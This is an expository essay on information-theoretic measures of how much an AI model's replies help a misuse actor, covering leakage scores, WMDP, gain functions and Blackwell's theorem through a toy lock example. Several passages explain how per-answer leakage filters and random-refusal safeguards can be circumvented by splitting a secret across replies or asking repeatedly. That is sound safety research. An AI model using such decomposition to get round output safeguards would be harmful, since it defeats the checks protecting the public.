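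Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent in a row of five locations, one of which contains food. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, and can eat it from one location away. Knowing which of five equally likely locations has the food takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. But the agent can eat immediately if the food is in any of the middle three locations, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. Merging those three leaves about 1.37 bits of semantic information, or about 60% of the total. The value of the information is about 22.1 bits, because an agent that goes too long without eating enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

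The value can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it. The amount counts every bit that affects survival, whether the effect is good or bad, so it can't be negative.

### Replacing survival with a harmful task

One could apply the method to misuse by replacing the system's survival with an actor's success at a harmful task, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't propose this. They criticize measures in which an outside scientist assigns the goal, as economists do with utility, because the information then has meaning for the scientist and not for the system. That objection matters less here, since an evaluator of uplift wants to know about one specified harm. The mathematics would change little, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention that viability could be the probability that the system ends up in a chosen set of states. Here, those could be the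 states in which the door is open.

Suppose a chatbot gives each of many burglars notes on a different house. The notes contain the ten-bit code and 1,000 bits about the furniture, and each burglar has one try. Shuffling the notes among the burglars reduces the success rate from 100% to 1 in 1,024. Shuffling only the parts about furniture changes nothing, so 10 of the 1,010 bits are semantic. If the last five switches are disconnected, the number drops to 5. Unlike the measures based on compression, this one counts only the bits that affect the outcome.

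To measure uplift, though, the evaluator should scramble only what the AI system contributed and leave the actor's other sources unchanged. If a sticker on each door already shows the code, the burglars can ignore the shuffled notes and still succeed, so the notes have a value of zero. Scrambling the stickers too would credit the chatbot with information that was already on the doors.

The evaluator should also scramble the whole conversation at once, because scoring its parts separately can overstate or miss their combined effect. In the first section's example, one slip of paper records coin tosses and the other records the code as altered by those tosses. Losing either slip reduces success to 1 in 1,024, so each slip's score would include nearly the whole improvement, and adding the two scores would count it twice. If the slips were instead two copies of the code, losing either one would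 not reduce success, so both would score zero.

After this change, the same amount can have very different values. A burglar who has narrowed the code down to two possibilities and learns the position of the switch that distinguishes them goes from a 50% chance to certainty. A burglar who knows nothing and learns the position of one switch goes from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512. Both learn 1 bit, but the value is 50 percentage points for the first and about 0.1 for the second. The amount is also 1 bit if the chatbot always gives the right code except for the last switch, which it always reverses. A burglar who enters that code always fails, and so is slightly worse off than one who guesses.

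The value therefore corresponds to uplift, and it is now a difference between two probabilities of success, not a number of bits. Those probabilities are easy to calculate for the lock. For a real task, somebody would have to choose a group of people and a time period, then observe or estimate how often those people succeed with the intact replies and with the scrambled ones.

### Information hazards

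In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Bostrom (2011) lists ways that true information can do harm. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He leaves out false information because its harm is often obvious. The research group Convergence Analysis points out that the definition requires only a risk, so a paper on a technology that later proves safe could still have been an information hazard.

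Bostrom classifies hazards by their effects and by the form the information takes. Misuse falls mainly under his category of enemy hazards, where information makes an adversary stronger. Four of the forms are particularly relevant to misuse.

A **data hazard** comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. The lock code is the obvious stand-in, at 10 bits.

An **idea hazard** comes from a general idea without the details. Sometimes showing that something is possible is enough, because a suitably prepared person can work out the rest. Suppose a burglar thinks it equally likely that this make of lock can or can't be opened without the code. News that a locksmith has done it gives the burglar one bit. A burglar who thought the chance was only one in 1,024 would get 10 bits, as many as from the code itself.

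An **attention hazard** comes from pointing out something that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search among a vast number of possible ways to do harm, so anything that narrows the search will help. If a magazine has published reviews of 1,024 locks, telling a burglar which one is weakest supplies up to 10 bits. For Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver, who remembers every review and has drawn every conclusion from them, the same tip may supply none.

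A **template hazard** comes from an example that people can imitate, such as a firm's way of organizing its work or a bad role model. For the lock, the example might be a film of a skilled locksmith at work. The film may contain billions of bits, and nobody could say how many matter without seeing what people can do after watching it.

A bit count cannot distinguish these four kinds of hazard. The same kind can carry one bit or ten, depending on what the receiver believed before, and different kinds can carry the same number. The count also leaves out how well prepared the receiver is. Learning that the lock can be opened without the code is of little use to someone who has no tools and does not know how to begin.

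Attention hazards also complicate the view that a dangerous fact in a library gives little uplift. Pointing an actor to a published fact adds nothing if the baseline includes everything the actor could find, but it might determine whether the actor succeeds if the baseline includes only what they would have found otherwise. Bostrom's argument supports using the second baseline, which is harder to estimate because it depends on how people search.

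Refusals can draw attention too. Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may infer that the idea is valuable. If a chatbot answers "no" to every wrong guess at the lock code but refuses to discuss the right one, the refusal reveals the code as clearly as a "yes" would.

### Sorting outputs by kind

Another approach gives up on quantity and classifies outputs by what people or machines do with them. Tong, Cortês and colleagues (2025), in *A First-Principles Based Risk Assessment Framework and the IEEE P3396 Standard*, describe the reasoning behind a draft recommended practice from the IEEE, an engineering association that writes technical standards. They argue that risk assessment for generative AI should concentrate on the effects of outputs, more than on how developers built the system. They distinguish four kinds of output:

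| Kind of output | Example | Main harms | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | A fake video of a real person | Deception, damage to reputations | Authenticity and consent |
| Knowledge | An answer to a factual question | Misinformation, bad decisions | Accuracy |
| Decision or action plan | Medical advice, a loan decision | Physical harm, financial loss, discrimination | Safety and fairness |
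| Control token | A password or a command | Security breaches, unauthorized actions | Security and privacy |

One output can belong to several kinds. A reply that explains how a lock works, recommends a time to visit and gives the code would count as knowledge, an action plan and a control token.

The classification handles lock codes, which the bit counts got badly wrong. A lock code is tiny by every count in the previous section, but the classification puts it with passwords and keys, which Tong and colleagues single out because they can grant access directly. They recommend that anyone who deploys a model in a product should filter its outputs for anything that looks like a key or personal data.

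The knowledge category is less suited to analyzing misuse. Tong and colleagues are mainly concerned there with users who trust a false answer, so they ask developers to make answers more accurate. If the user is a burglar, greater accuracy makes the answer more dangerous. Tong and colleagues address deliberate misuse elsewhere, for example by asking developers to block instructions for violence, but an output's category doesn't show whether its accuracy protects people or endangers them.

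The categories also have no baseline. The right code, a wrong code and a code already on the sticker are all control tokens. A company could use the classification to decide which replies to examine first, but it would need another measure to determine how much any of them would help.

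## Measuring what an actor learns from a model's answers

One way to measure how much a reply would help an actor is to compare the actor's beliefs before and after reading it. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses this comparison to define a score, called impermissible information leakage, for dangerous answers. The paper is the most direct attempt to apply information theory to the problem.

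They start from a question with one correct answer, such as the code of the ten-switch lock. Let p₀ be the probability that the actor gives to the correct answer at the start, and p₁ the probability after seeing the model's outputs. The correct answer has a surprisal of −log₂ p₀ at the start and −log₂ p₁ at the end. The drop in surprisal is the pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI = −log₂ p₀ − (−log₂ p₁) = log₂(p₁/p₀)

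"Pointwise" means that PMI concerns one answer and one set of outputs. Averaging PMI over all possible answers and outputs gives ordinary mutual information. A hint that reveals the settings of five of the ten switches raises the probability of the right code from 1/1,024 to 1/32, so its PMI is 5 bits.

A simpler test would check whether the actor's best guess changes from wrong to right, but Glukhov and colleagues consider this too coarse. A burglar choosing among four codes might think the right one is most likely, at 40%, and later become 95% sure of it. His best guess is right both times, so the test would record no change.

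PMI handles two cases that earlier measures could not. A wrong code doesn't raise the score, because believing it doesn't make the right code more probable. The score also counts what a model works out. When a chatbot multiplies 17 by 19, Carnap and Bar-Hillel's ideal receiver learns nothing, but a burglar who can't multiply may go from giving the right code a probability of 1 in 1,024 to being nearly certain of it.

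### Weighting by the final probability

PMI depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both score log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. Yet the first actor now probably has the answer, and the second almost certainly doesn't. Glukhov and colleagues therefore multiply the PMI by the final probability to get impermissible information leakage (IIL):

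IIL = p₁ log₂(p₁/p₀)

The first case now scores 0.9 × 3.17 ≈ 2.85 bits and the second about 0.03. The table adds four more cases.

| Start | End | Change (percentage points) | PMI (bits) | IIL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +80 | 3.17 | 2.85 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | +0.8 | 3.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +50 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.501 | +50 | 8.97 | 4.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −25 | −1 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −50 | minus infinity | 0 |

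The weighting removes the worst anomaly, but the score still isn't proportional to the change in probability. A rise of 50 percentage points scores 1 bit if the probability began at 0.5 and about 4.5 bits if it began at 0.001.

The last two rows show a smaller oddity. An output that half-persuades the actor to drop the correct answer gets a negative score, while one that fully persuades the actor gets zero, the same as an output that changes nothing. An evaluator looking at one reply can treat both as harmless. But in an average over many questions, negative scores would cancel some of the positive ones, even though misleading the actor about one lock doesn't make another harder to open.

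### Counting only the dangerous answers

A question can have several dangerous answers, since more than one set of instructions might open a lock. Let A be the set of dangerous answers and h everything the actor has gathered from the outputs. The general score is then a sum over A:

IIL = Σ p(a|h) log₂ [p(a|h) / p(a)], for every answer a in A

The expected leakage is the average of this score over the model's possible outputs. Mutual information uses the same formula but sums over all answers, dangerous or not.

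The difference between summing over all answers and summing over only the dangerous ones matters when an actor becomes confident of something false. Suppose a chatbot convinces a burglar that a wrong code is the right one. He began with 1,024 equally likely codes and ends up certain, so the sum over all answers gives 10 bits, as much as if he had learned the real code. A developer who had promised to keep mutual information low would have broken that promise, even though the burglar will fail to open the door. The sum over dangerous answers gives zero. Glukhov and colleagues chose this narrower sum because a developer has no need to stop an actor from becoming sure of a harmless answer.

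### A limit on leakage over several answers

Glukhov and colleagues also define a guarantee for safeguards, modeled on differential privacy, a framework that limits how much any one person's record can affect published data. A safeguard meets their standard if the expected leakage to an actor who asks k questions is at most ε bits. This limit must hold for the worst choice of questions and for every starting belief in a specified set. The leakage is averaged only over the randomness in the model's outputs.

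Checking every combination of k questions soon becomes impossible, so they also consider a safeguard that limits each answer to ε separately. Such a safeguard doesn't need to know what the actor asked before, which is realistic because an actor can open a new conversation for every question. Their composition theorem gives a limit for the total:

expected leakage over k answers ≤ kε + D

D measures how strongly the model's answers depend on each other once the correct answer to the dangerous question is fixed. If they don't depend on each other, D is zero, and ten answers limited to 0.1 bits each can leak at most 1 bit.

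The two slips of paper from the first section, one with coin tosses and the other with the lock code as altered by them, show why the theorem includes D. (Cryptographers call this a one-time pad.) Each slip leaks 0 bits on its own, but the two together leak 10 bits. The theorem accounts for this because, once the code is fixed, the first slip completely determines the second, so D is 10 bits. In this case, the limit on single answers adds no protection, and all the protection depends on knowing D.

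Glukhov and colleagues suggest that D might be zero when the model's answers all follow from a single true value that the model knows. The coin tosses violate that condition because they don't follow from the code. Real knowledge can have the same structure. Two facts may be useless for a task separately but decisive together, and it may be that neither follows from the answer to the dangerous question.

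Even an ordinary pair of hints can cause trouble. Suppose one reply gives the first five switches and another gives the last five.

- Either hint alone raises the probability of the right code from 1/1,024 to 1/32. The PMI is 5 bits and the leakage is 5/32, or about 0.16 bits.
- Both hints together raise it to 1. The PMI is 10 bits and the leakage is also 10 bits.

In this example, PMI is additive but leakage is not. The two hints together leak 10 bits, although the theorem seems to limit the total to about 0.31 bits, since both hints follow from the code and D is therefore zero. The proof uses the rules of mutual information, which treat the code as random, so it averages over all 1,024 codes that the burglar considers possible, with the chatbot's hints changing to match each one. The actual code contributes only 5/1,024 of a bit to that average from each hint and 10/1,024 from both, and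 the limit holds. But an evaluator who tests a real chatbot on a real lock, where the code is fixed, will measure 0.16 bits for each reply and 10 for the pair, so a filter that let through every reply below 0.2 bits would reveal the whole code.

The remedy is again to score all the replies an actor has received together, as the definition of h allows. This works in a test, where the evaluator knows which replies went to the same actor. A company with millions of users often can't know this, because one person may use several accounts or combine its answers with another company's.

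### The cost to honest users

The 2024 version of the paper describes a simple safeguard, based on a technique that survey researchers use to protect people who answer sensitive questions. The system gives the model's real answer with probability t and otherwise returns a safe response, such as an empty one. If L is the most that any single answer could be expected to leak, the safeguard sets

t = ε / L

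or t = 1 if L is already below the limit. Safe responses are useless to an honest user, so the usefulness of the system also falls to a fraction t of what it was. For the lock, an answer can leak up to 10 bits. Limiting the leakage to 0.1 bits per answer means t = 0.01, and the system leaves 99% of honest questions unanswered.

The protection is weak considering what is sacrificed for it. One burglar in 100 still receives the complete code on the first try, because the limit applies to the average. A burglar who asks 100 times, with a fresh random draw each time, has a 63% chance of getting it. The theorem permits this too, since 100 answers at 0.1 bits each add up to 10 bits.

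Random silence is a crude method, and a better one might refuse only some questions. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a more general bound, which applies to any safeguard that limits leakage to ε per answer. What an honest user can learn from an answer, in bits, is at most the sum of three terms:

1. the limit ε;
2. the uncertainty that would remain about the honest user's question if the answer to the dangerous question were known;
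3. whatever the answer teaches the actor about harmless answers to the dangerous question.

(The bound uses the dangerous question and the starting belief that make the second and third terms smallest in total.)

An owner who has forgotten the code asks the same question as a burglar, so the second term is zero. For someone who wants to know which paint suits the door, the second term is large, because knowing the code wouldn't help to choose a colour. The loss therefore falls on people whose honest questions overlap with dangerous ones, which in practice would include some virologists and security engineers. The third term could in principle raise the limit for these people, but the 2025 version of *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* warns that this may be hard to achieve. Because the bound is only an upper limit, it shows that some loss is unavoidable for the owner but doesn't guarantee that the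 person choosing paint will get a useful answer.

### What the score depends on

The highest possible leakage is −log₂ p₀, which an actor reaches by becoming certain of the correct answer. An actor with no idea which of four options is right starts at p₀ = 0.25 and can score at most 2 bits. An actor misled by a bad tip, who gave the right option only a 1 in 1,024 chance, can score up to 10 bits. If both become certain after reading the same reply, they end up with the same knowledge, but the second scores five times as high. A high average can therefore mean that the model taught the actor a great deal or that the actor began with confident mistakes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that different starting probabilities make actors difficult to compare.

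The starting probability, p₀, is also the baseline. In their measurements, a small language model stands in for the actor because its probability for each option is directly available, and it starts with only what it learned in training. Using web search as the baseline would mean giving the actor the search results before measuring p₀. The measured leakage might then be much smaller, and it would be closer to what official thresholds mean by uplift.

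A more skilled actor wouldn't necessarily have a higher leakage score, because they may understand the outputs better, which raises p₁, but may also have known more at the start, which raises p₀. Research on privacy faces the same difficulty. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) tests how well an attacker can estimate a company's costs and profit margins from the prompts it sends to a language model. An estimate of a margin counts as a hit if it is within 5 percentage points, and the main comparison is between the hit rate after 16 linked prompts and the hit rate after one. Each hit rate is a lower bound on what the model's provider could learn, since a better attacker might extract more from the same prompts. However, one attacker's advantage over another is not a bound, and neither is leakage.

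*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) defines a game in which an adversary tries to infer a yes/no fact about hidden text from a model's harmless outputs, and derives an optimal adversary. Using an optimal adversary means the result doesn't depend on one particular attacker's skill, but it requires probability distributions over the possible models and hidden texts. These are easier to specify for a game than for a person planning harm.

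Measuring leakage also requires someone to know the correct answer. This is possible for a lock code or a textbook fact, but not for questions that nobody has solved yet, where a very capable model might give the most uplift. For open-ended tasks, the evaluator would have to list every set of instructions that works, and that list would be hazardous.

Giving the actor the question also helps them. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), another privacy paper, studies AI research agents that consult private company documents and send searches to the open web. An adversary sees only the accumulated searches. The paper distinguishes three things the adversary might do: guess what the agent is researching, answer given questions about the private documents, or state true facts about the company without any questions. It notes that testing with given questions slightly overestimates leakage, because the questions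 direct the adversary to connections it might have missed. Glukhov and colleagues' score has the same bias. It credits an actor who can answer the right question, but a real actor may not know what to ask. For this reason, Bostrom counted drawing attention to a fact as a hazard in itself.

Finally, leakage, like a plain count of bits, does not account for what the information lets an actor do. It also gives three bits about a minor detail the same score as three bits about a step the whole plan depends on. A gain function, a table of what each guess is worth to the actor, can supply the missing weights.

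### WMDP, the source of the questions

Glukhov and colleagues found that leakage can build up over several answers that each look acceptable. They took their questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public multiple-choice benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents a public test of hazardous knowledge designed not to spread that knowledge. Academics and technical consultants wrote questions on topics that lead up to the dangerous knowledge, lie close to it or form one component of it. At least two experts from different organizations checked each question, and the team removed any that experts flagged as sensitive. The final version has 3,668 four-option questions, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry.

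Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but that a high-scoring model isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

They tested the proxy on 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive. A small model, Zephyr-7B, had similar accuracy on the withheld and the public questions, both before and after further training designed to remove its hazardous knowledge. So the public questions seem to track knowledge of more sensitive facts, at least for this model. The comparison can't show whether either set tracks the ability to do harm, since both consist of multiple-choice questions.

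The leakage score treats knowing the correct answer as impermissible, but reviewers of the WMDP benchmark released only questions that they did not consider explicitly dangerous. The 2025 version of the leakage paper acknowledges this mismatch and uses only questions that automated safety filters flag as unsafe, so "impermissible" in effect means whatever those filters flag.

Some multiple-choice questions can also be answered correctly without the knowledge they are meant to test. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of removing hazardous material from training data, found that always picking the longest option gets 46% on WMDP's biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. It therefore also used a subset of 868 questions that excluded those three other models could answer from the options alone. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM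 Unlearning* (2025) found a hint of the same weakness in the cybersecurity questions. The correct option was the longest for 52% of the 21 questions on which a model did better after an attempt to restore deleted knowledge, compared with 14% of the 7 other questions. The sample is tiny, but some of the improvement may have come from the model getting better at recognizing what correct options look like, rather than from recovering knowledge.

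A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may not be using a trick. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, points out that the model may infer the question from the options and then answer it properly. Even so, the options distort a leakage score, because a real actor has no such list to choose from. A burglar at the lock needs 10 bits to pick the right code out of 1,024. If a test shows him four codes, one of them correct, it has already supplied 8 bits, and he can get the other 2 by learning that three of the codes are wrong.

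By 2026, freely downloadable models could answer most WMDP questions. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives accuracies of 86.4% on biology and 76.5% on chemistry for Llama 4 Maverick, and 86.3% and 73.3% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. If the baseline includes such a model, a new one has little room to improve on this test, even if it might add a lot to a real project. Developers have become careful about what they claim from the scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still uses the chemistry questions, but warns that higher accuracy doesn't by itself show an operational ability to make chemical weapons. The test doesn't check whether the model would help a user in conversation or could apply its knowledge to a task with many steps.

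## What the information is worth to an actor

Computer security researchers faced a similar problem when they tried to measure how much a program reveals about a secret, such as a password. By 2009 they were settling on mutual information as the measure. That year the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith published an example of two programs in which the one that leaks fewer bits is far more dangerous. He and others then developed measures based on what someone can do with a leak.

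### Eight bits that are worth more than nine

*Quantitative security* (2025), a set of Aarhus University course slides, reproduces Smith's argument. The secret is a 64-bit number, with all values equally likely. Program A prints the whole secret if its last three bits are all zero, which happens one time in eight, and otherwise prints the number 1. Program B always prints the last nine bits.

Neither program does anything random, so the secret fully determines the output, and the mutual information is simply the entropy of the output. Program A prints 1 with probability 7/8. It can also print any of 2⁶¹ secrets, each with probability 2⁻⁶⁴ and therefore a surprisal of 64 bits:

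H(output of A) = 7/8 × log₂(8/7) + 2⁶¹ × 2⁻⁶⁴ × 64 ≈ 0.17 + 8 = 8.17 bits

Program B has 2⁹ = 512 equally likely outputs, so its entropy is 9 bits. By this measure B leaks slightly more.

Suppose an attacker sees the output and has one try at guessing the secret. With program A, the attacker succeeds at least one time in eight, because A prints the whole secret that often. With program B, 55 bits are still unknown, so the chance is 1 in 2⁵⁵, or about one in 36 quadrillion. A's total of 8 bits is an average of 64 bits one time in eight and nothing the rest of the time, so it obscures the only case that matters, in which the attacker gets the whole secret.

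The remaining uncertainty doesn't help either. Fano's inequality uses it to calculate a minimum failure rate for a single guess, which is about 85% for both programs. Program A's attacker fails 87.5% of the time, close to that minimum, while program B's fails practically always. Both programs leave about 55 bits of uncertainty, so no formula based only on that number could separate them much better.

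### Measuring the chance of a correct guess

Smith's remedy was to start from the attacker's chance of success. The vulnerability of a secret, V(X), is the probability of its most likely value, which is the best anyone can do with one guess. Min-entropy is the same quantity in bits:

H∞(X) = −log₂ V(X)

Min-entropy and ordinary entropy are the same when all values are equally likely. They differ in the town where half the owners keep the factory code on their ten-switch locks. The entropy there is about 6 bits, but the min-entropy is 1 bit, because a burglar who tries the factory code succeeds half the time.

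After an output Y, the attacker picks the value that is now most likely. Averaging the chance of success over all possible outputs gives V(X|Y), and the min-entropy leakage is

log₂ [V(X|Y) / V(X)]

Program A raises the chance from 2⁻⁶⁴ to about 2⁻³, so it leaks about 61 bits. Program B raises it to 2⁻⁵⁵, so it leaks 9 bits. The ranking is now correct, with A leaking more than B.

Min-entropy leakage, like pointwise mutual information, depends only on a ratio of probabilities, so a rise from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 512 counts as much as a rise from 50% to 100%.

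Another limitation Smith described is that programs with the same leakage can pose different threats. Program C always prints all of the secret except its last three bits, so an attacker with one guess succeeds one time in eight, and the leakage is about 61 bits, as for program A. If the attacker gets several guesses, C is clearly worse, because eight guesses are certain to succeed. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, A may be worse, because its attacker knows when the output is the real secret and can guess only then. *Quantitative Information Flow Metrics* claims that one can construct infinitely many programs on which the proposed leakage measures conflict.

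### Stating what each guess is worth

Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, let the evaluator say what the attacker is after. A gain function g(w, x) is a table that gives the worth of each guess or action w in each state of the world x. It can reward a guess that is nearly right, a guess at part of the secret, or success within a set number of tries. Before any output, the best available action has an expected gain of

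V_g(X) = the largest value of Σ p(x) g(w, x) over all actions w

After seeing the output, the attacker chooses the action with the highest expected gain, and V_g(X|Y) is his average gain. The g-leakage is log₂ [V_g(X|Y) / V_g(X)]. Min-entropy leakage is the special case in which the right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess is worth 0.

Two chatbots asked for the code to the ten-switch lock behave like programs A and C. The erratic chatbot gives the full code in one conversation out of eight, at random, and refuses otherwise. The steady chatbot always gives the first seven switches and never the last three. The mutual information is 1.25 bits for the erratic chatbot and 7 bits for the steady one. The table shows the burglar's expected gain in four situations, with the g-leakage in brackets. Opening the door is worth 1 and failing is worth 0, except in the row with the alarm, where leaving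 empty-handed is worth 0.5 and setting off the alarm is worth 0.

| Situation | No chatbot | Erratic chatbot | Steady chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 0.001 | 0.126 (7.01 bits) | 0.125 (7 bits) |
| Eight tries | 0.008 | 0.132 (4.08 bits) | 1 (7 bits) |
| One try, and a wrong code sets off an alarm | 0.5 | 0.563 (0.17 bits) | 0.5 (0 bits) |
| One try, and only the last three switches matter | 0.125 | 0.234 (0.91 bits) | 0.125 (0 bits) |

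The replies are the same in every row, but their usefulness to the burglar changes. With eight tries, the steady chatbot is much more useful than the erratic one. With an alarm, the steady chatbot is useless. Seven guesses in eight would be wrong, so the burglar does better to go home, as he would have done without the chatbot. The erratic chatbot still helps him, because he can wait for a conversation in which it gives the code.

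If we score the alarm row as 1, 0 and −1 instead of 1, 0.5 and 0, the burglar makes the same decisions, but his gain without a chatbot becomes zero, so the ratio used to calculate the bits in brackets is undefined. The difference between two expected gains is still defined. It is also closer to uplift, which compares two situations.

### The value of information

The value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision with it, minus the expected result of the best decision without it. Decision analysts have used this difference for decades. *The Value of Information in War* recounts that Ronald Howard of Stanford University introduced information value theory in 1966.

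The usual example is deciding whether to buy an umbrella. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, and an umbrella costs $25. Going without one has an expected cost of $50, so buying makes sense. Someone with a perfect forecast would buy only on the rainy days, at an average cost of $2.50, so the forecast is worth $22.50. If the umbrella cost $60, going without would make sense, and the forecast would be worth $44 because it would reduce the expected cost from $50 to $6. If the umbrella cost $1, the forecast would be worth 90 cents. In all three cases, the forecast resolves the same 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the rain.

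Information with more bits can also be worth less. In *Bits, Bangs, or Bucks?*, a paper on military planning, Washburn imagines a commander who sees a tank that has a 90% chance of being the enemy's and a 10% chance of being friendly. Its serial number is equally likely to be odd or even. Learning whose tank it is yields 0.469 bits, and learning whether the number is odd or even yields a full bit, but only whose tank it is matters to the decision to fire. Washburn's second rule is that information has no value to a decision-maker who lacks the power to use it.

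Washburn also notes that the expected value of information can be zero but never negative. An ideal decision-maker knows how reliable the source is and can always ignore it. A real actor may trust a chatbot's wrong answer and end up worse off, so the calculated value is what the output could be worth to someone who used it as well as possible.

### Why no single number ranks all outputs

The statistician David Blackwell's work shows that no single number puts outputs in the right order for every actor, so someone still has to fill in a gain function.

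Blackwell compared "experiments", by which he meant any sources, such as blood tests or chatbots, whose output depends, perhaps with some randomness, on the state of the world. One source is a degraded copy of another (economists call it a garbling) if someone could produce its outputs from the other's outputs alone, by deleting details, merging cases or adding random errors. Blackwell's theorem, as Kosenko (2021) states it, is that every decision-maker who maximizes expected utility will prefer one source to another if and only if the second is a degraded copy of the first.

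The "if" is easy to see. Anyone who has the better source can make the degraded copy themselves, and so can do whatever the owner of the copy can do. The "only if" is harder. It means that a source that is not a degraded copy of its rival is strictly more useful for some decision, however poor it looks otherwise. Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) proved this only for a world with two possible states. By 1953, Sherman and Stein had proved it for experiments with a finite number of outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* removed that restriction that year.

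An example on slides from École Polytechnique can be adapted to a lock whose code is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. An informant always rules out one of the two wrong codes, chosen at random. A faulty detector tests whether the code is 3. It reads "yes" three times in four when the code is 3, and "no" two times in three when it isn't.

| | No source | Informant | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the code (bits) | 0 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
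| Chance of entering the right code in one try | 33.3% | 50% | 47.2% |
| Chance of correctly saying whether the code is number 3 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.4% |

The informant supplies about five times as many bits and is better for opening the lock. According to the slides, the detector is never better for that task, whatever the starting probabilities, although the two can tie. But someone who only needs to know whether the code is number 3, perhaps to order the right spare part, gets nothing from the informant and a little from the detector, so neither source is a degraded copy of the other.

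Scoring each source with a number ranks the informant above, below or level with the detector, and each of these rankings is wrong for one of the two people. The same is true of every pair of sources in which neither is a degraded copy of the other, and such pairs are common. Gain functions don't solve this problem. According to the slides, one source leaks no more than another, whatever the starting probabilities and gain function, if and only if it is a degraded copy of the other. McIver and colleagues proved the harder half of this result in 2014.

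QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online economics lecture, gives an equivalent condition in terms of uncertainty. The better source must reduce expected uncertainty at least as much as the other for every concave measure of uncertainty (roughly, every measure that never rises, on average, when someone learns something). Entropy is one of these measures, so a source with fewer bits of mutual information can't be better for everyone, but a source with more bits may still be worse for somebody.

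Outputs can be ranked without a full gain function in two ways. One is to compare two outputs only when one is a degraded copy of the other. If a filter deletes passages from a chatbot's replies and adds nothing, no ideal actor can prefer the filtered version, whatever his goal. The other is to restrict the decisions considered. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) proposes two rankings that compare more pairs than Blackwell's does and applies them to decisions between two actions. Whether to attempt a burglary is such a decision, but most real projects involve many more choices.

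### When bits do track value

Searching among equally likely candidates is the most favourable case for bits. A burglar who tries the 1,024 codes one after another needs 512.5 tries on average. Each bit of information halves the number of codes left, and so roughly halves the number of tries:

| Bits known | Codes left | Average tries | Time at ten seconds a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 512.5 | 85 minutes |
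| 1 | 512 | 256.5 | 43 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 16.5 | under 3 minutes |
| 9 | 2 | 1.5 | 15 seconds |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 seconds |

Even here, bits measure the proportion of work saved, not the amount. The first bit saves 256 tries and the last saves half a try. If the burglar has time for only 32 tries, the first five bits raise his chance of success from about 3% to 100%, each doubling it, and the other five don't change it.

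The relationship also weakens when some candidates are more likely than others. *Asymptotic information leakage under one-try attacks* cites a 1994 result by James Massey that the average number of guesses is at least 2^(H−2) + 1 when the entropy H is at least 2 bits. Bultan (2021), in *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels*, warns that this lower bound may not be tight. It is about 17 guesses both for the town with the popular factory code and for a town with 64 equally likely codes, but the actual averages are 257 and 32.5. Even the averages can mislead, because a burglar with one try is more likely to succeed in the first town.

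J. L. Kelly, a colleague of Shannon's at Bell Laboratories, found a case in which bits measure value exactly. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagines a gambler whose private wire brings him baseball results before the bookmakers hear them. The teams are evenly matched and the bets pay even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler bets everything and doubles his money each time.

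Suppose instead that the wire is right with probability q and wrong with probability p. Betting everything would maximize his expected wealth, but sooner or later a wrong tip would ruin him. Kelly has him bet a fixed fraction ℓ of his money each time. His wealth is multiplied by 1 + ℓ after a win and by 1 − ℓ after a loss, so in the long run its logarithm grows per bet by

G = q log₂(1 + ℓ) + p log₂(1 − ℓ)

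This is highest when ℓ = q − p, and the maximum is

G = 1 + p log₂ p + q log₂ q

which is the mutual information between the wire and the game. A wire that is right 99% of the time supplies 0.919 bits per game, the same figure as for Shannon's noisy line. The gambler bets 98% of his money each time, and it grows by a factor of 2^0.919, or about 1.89, per bet. If a wire is right 75% of the time, it supplies 0.189 bits, and his money grows by about 14% per bet. When the odds are unfair but the track takes no commission, the wire still increases the growth rate by exactly the information it carries.

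Kelly notes that this result depends on the gambler being able to reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes. He also describes a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the best prospect every time. He makes an average of 98 cents a week with the 99% wire and 50 cents with the 75% wire. The better wire carries almost five times the information but earns him about twice as much. A person planning a single harmful act is more like this gambler, or like one who has to stop after a few bets. Kelly says the right strategy for a gambler who has to stop after a few bets depends on how he compares being broke with having a fortune.

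Engineers were already designing radar detectors to maximize the rate of information, on the assumption that more bits must be better. Kelly wrote that "without further analysis such a procedure is unjustified". He thought the general solution was to specify how bad each error is, which would usually depend on things outside the communication system.

### What a table of harms would require

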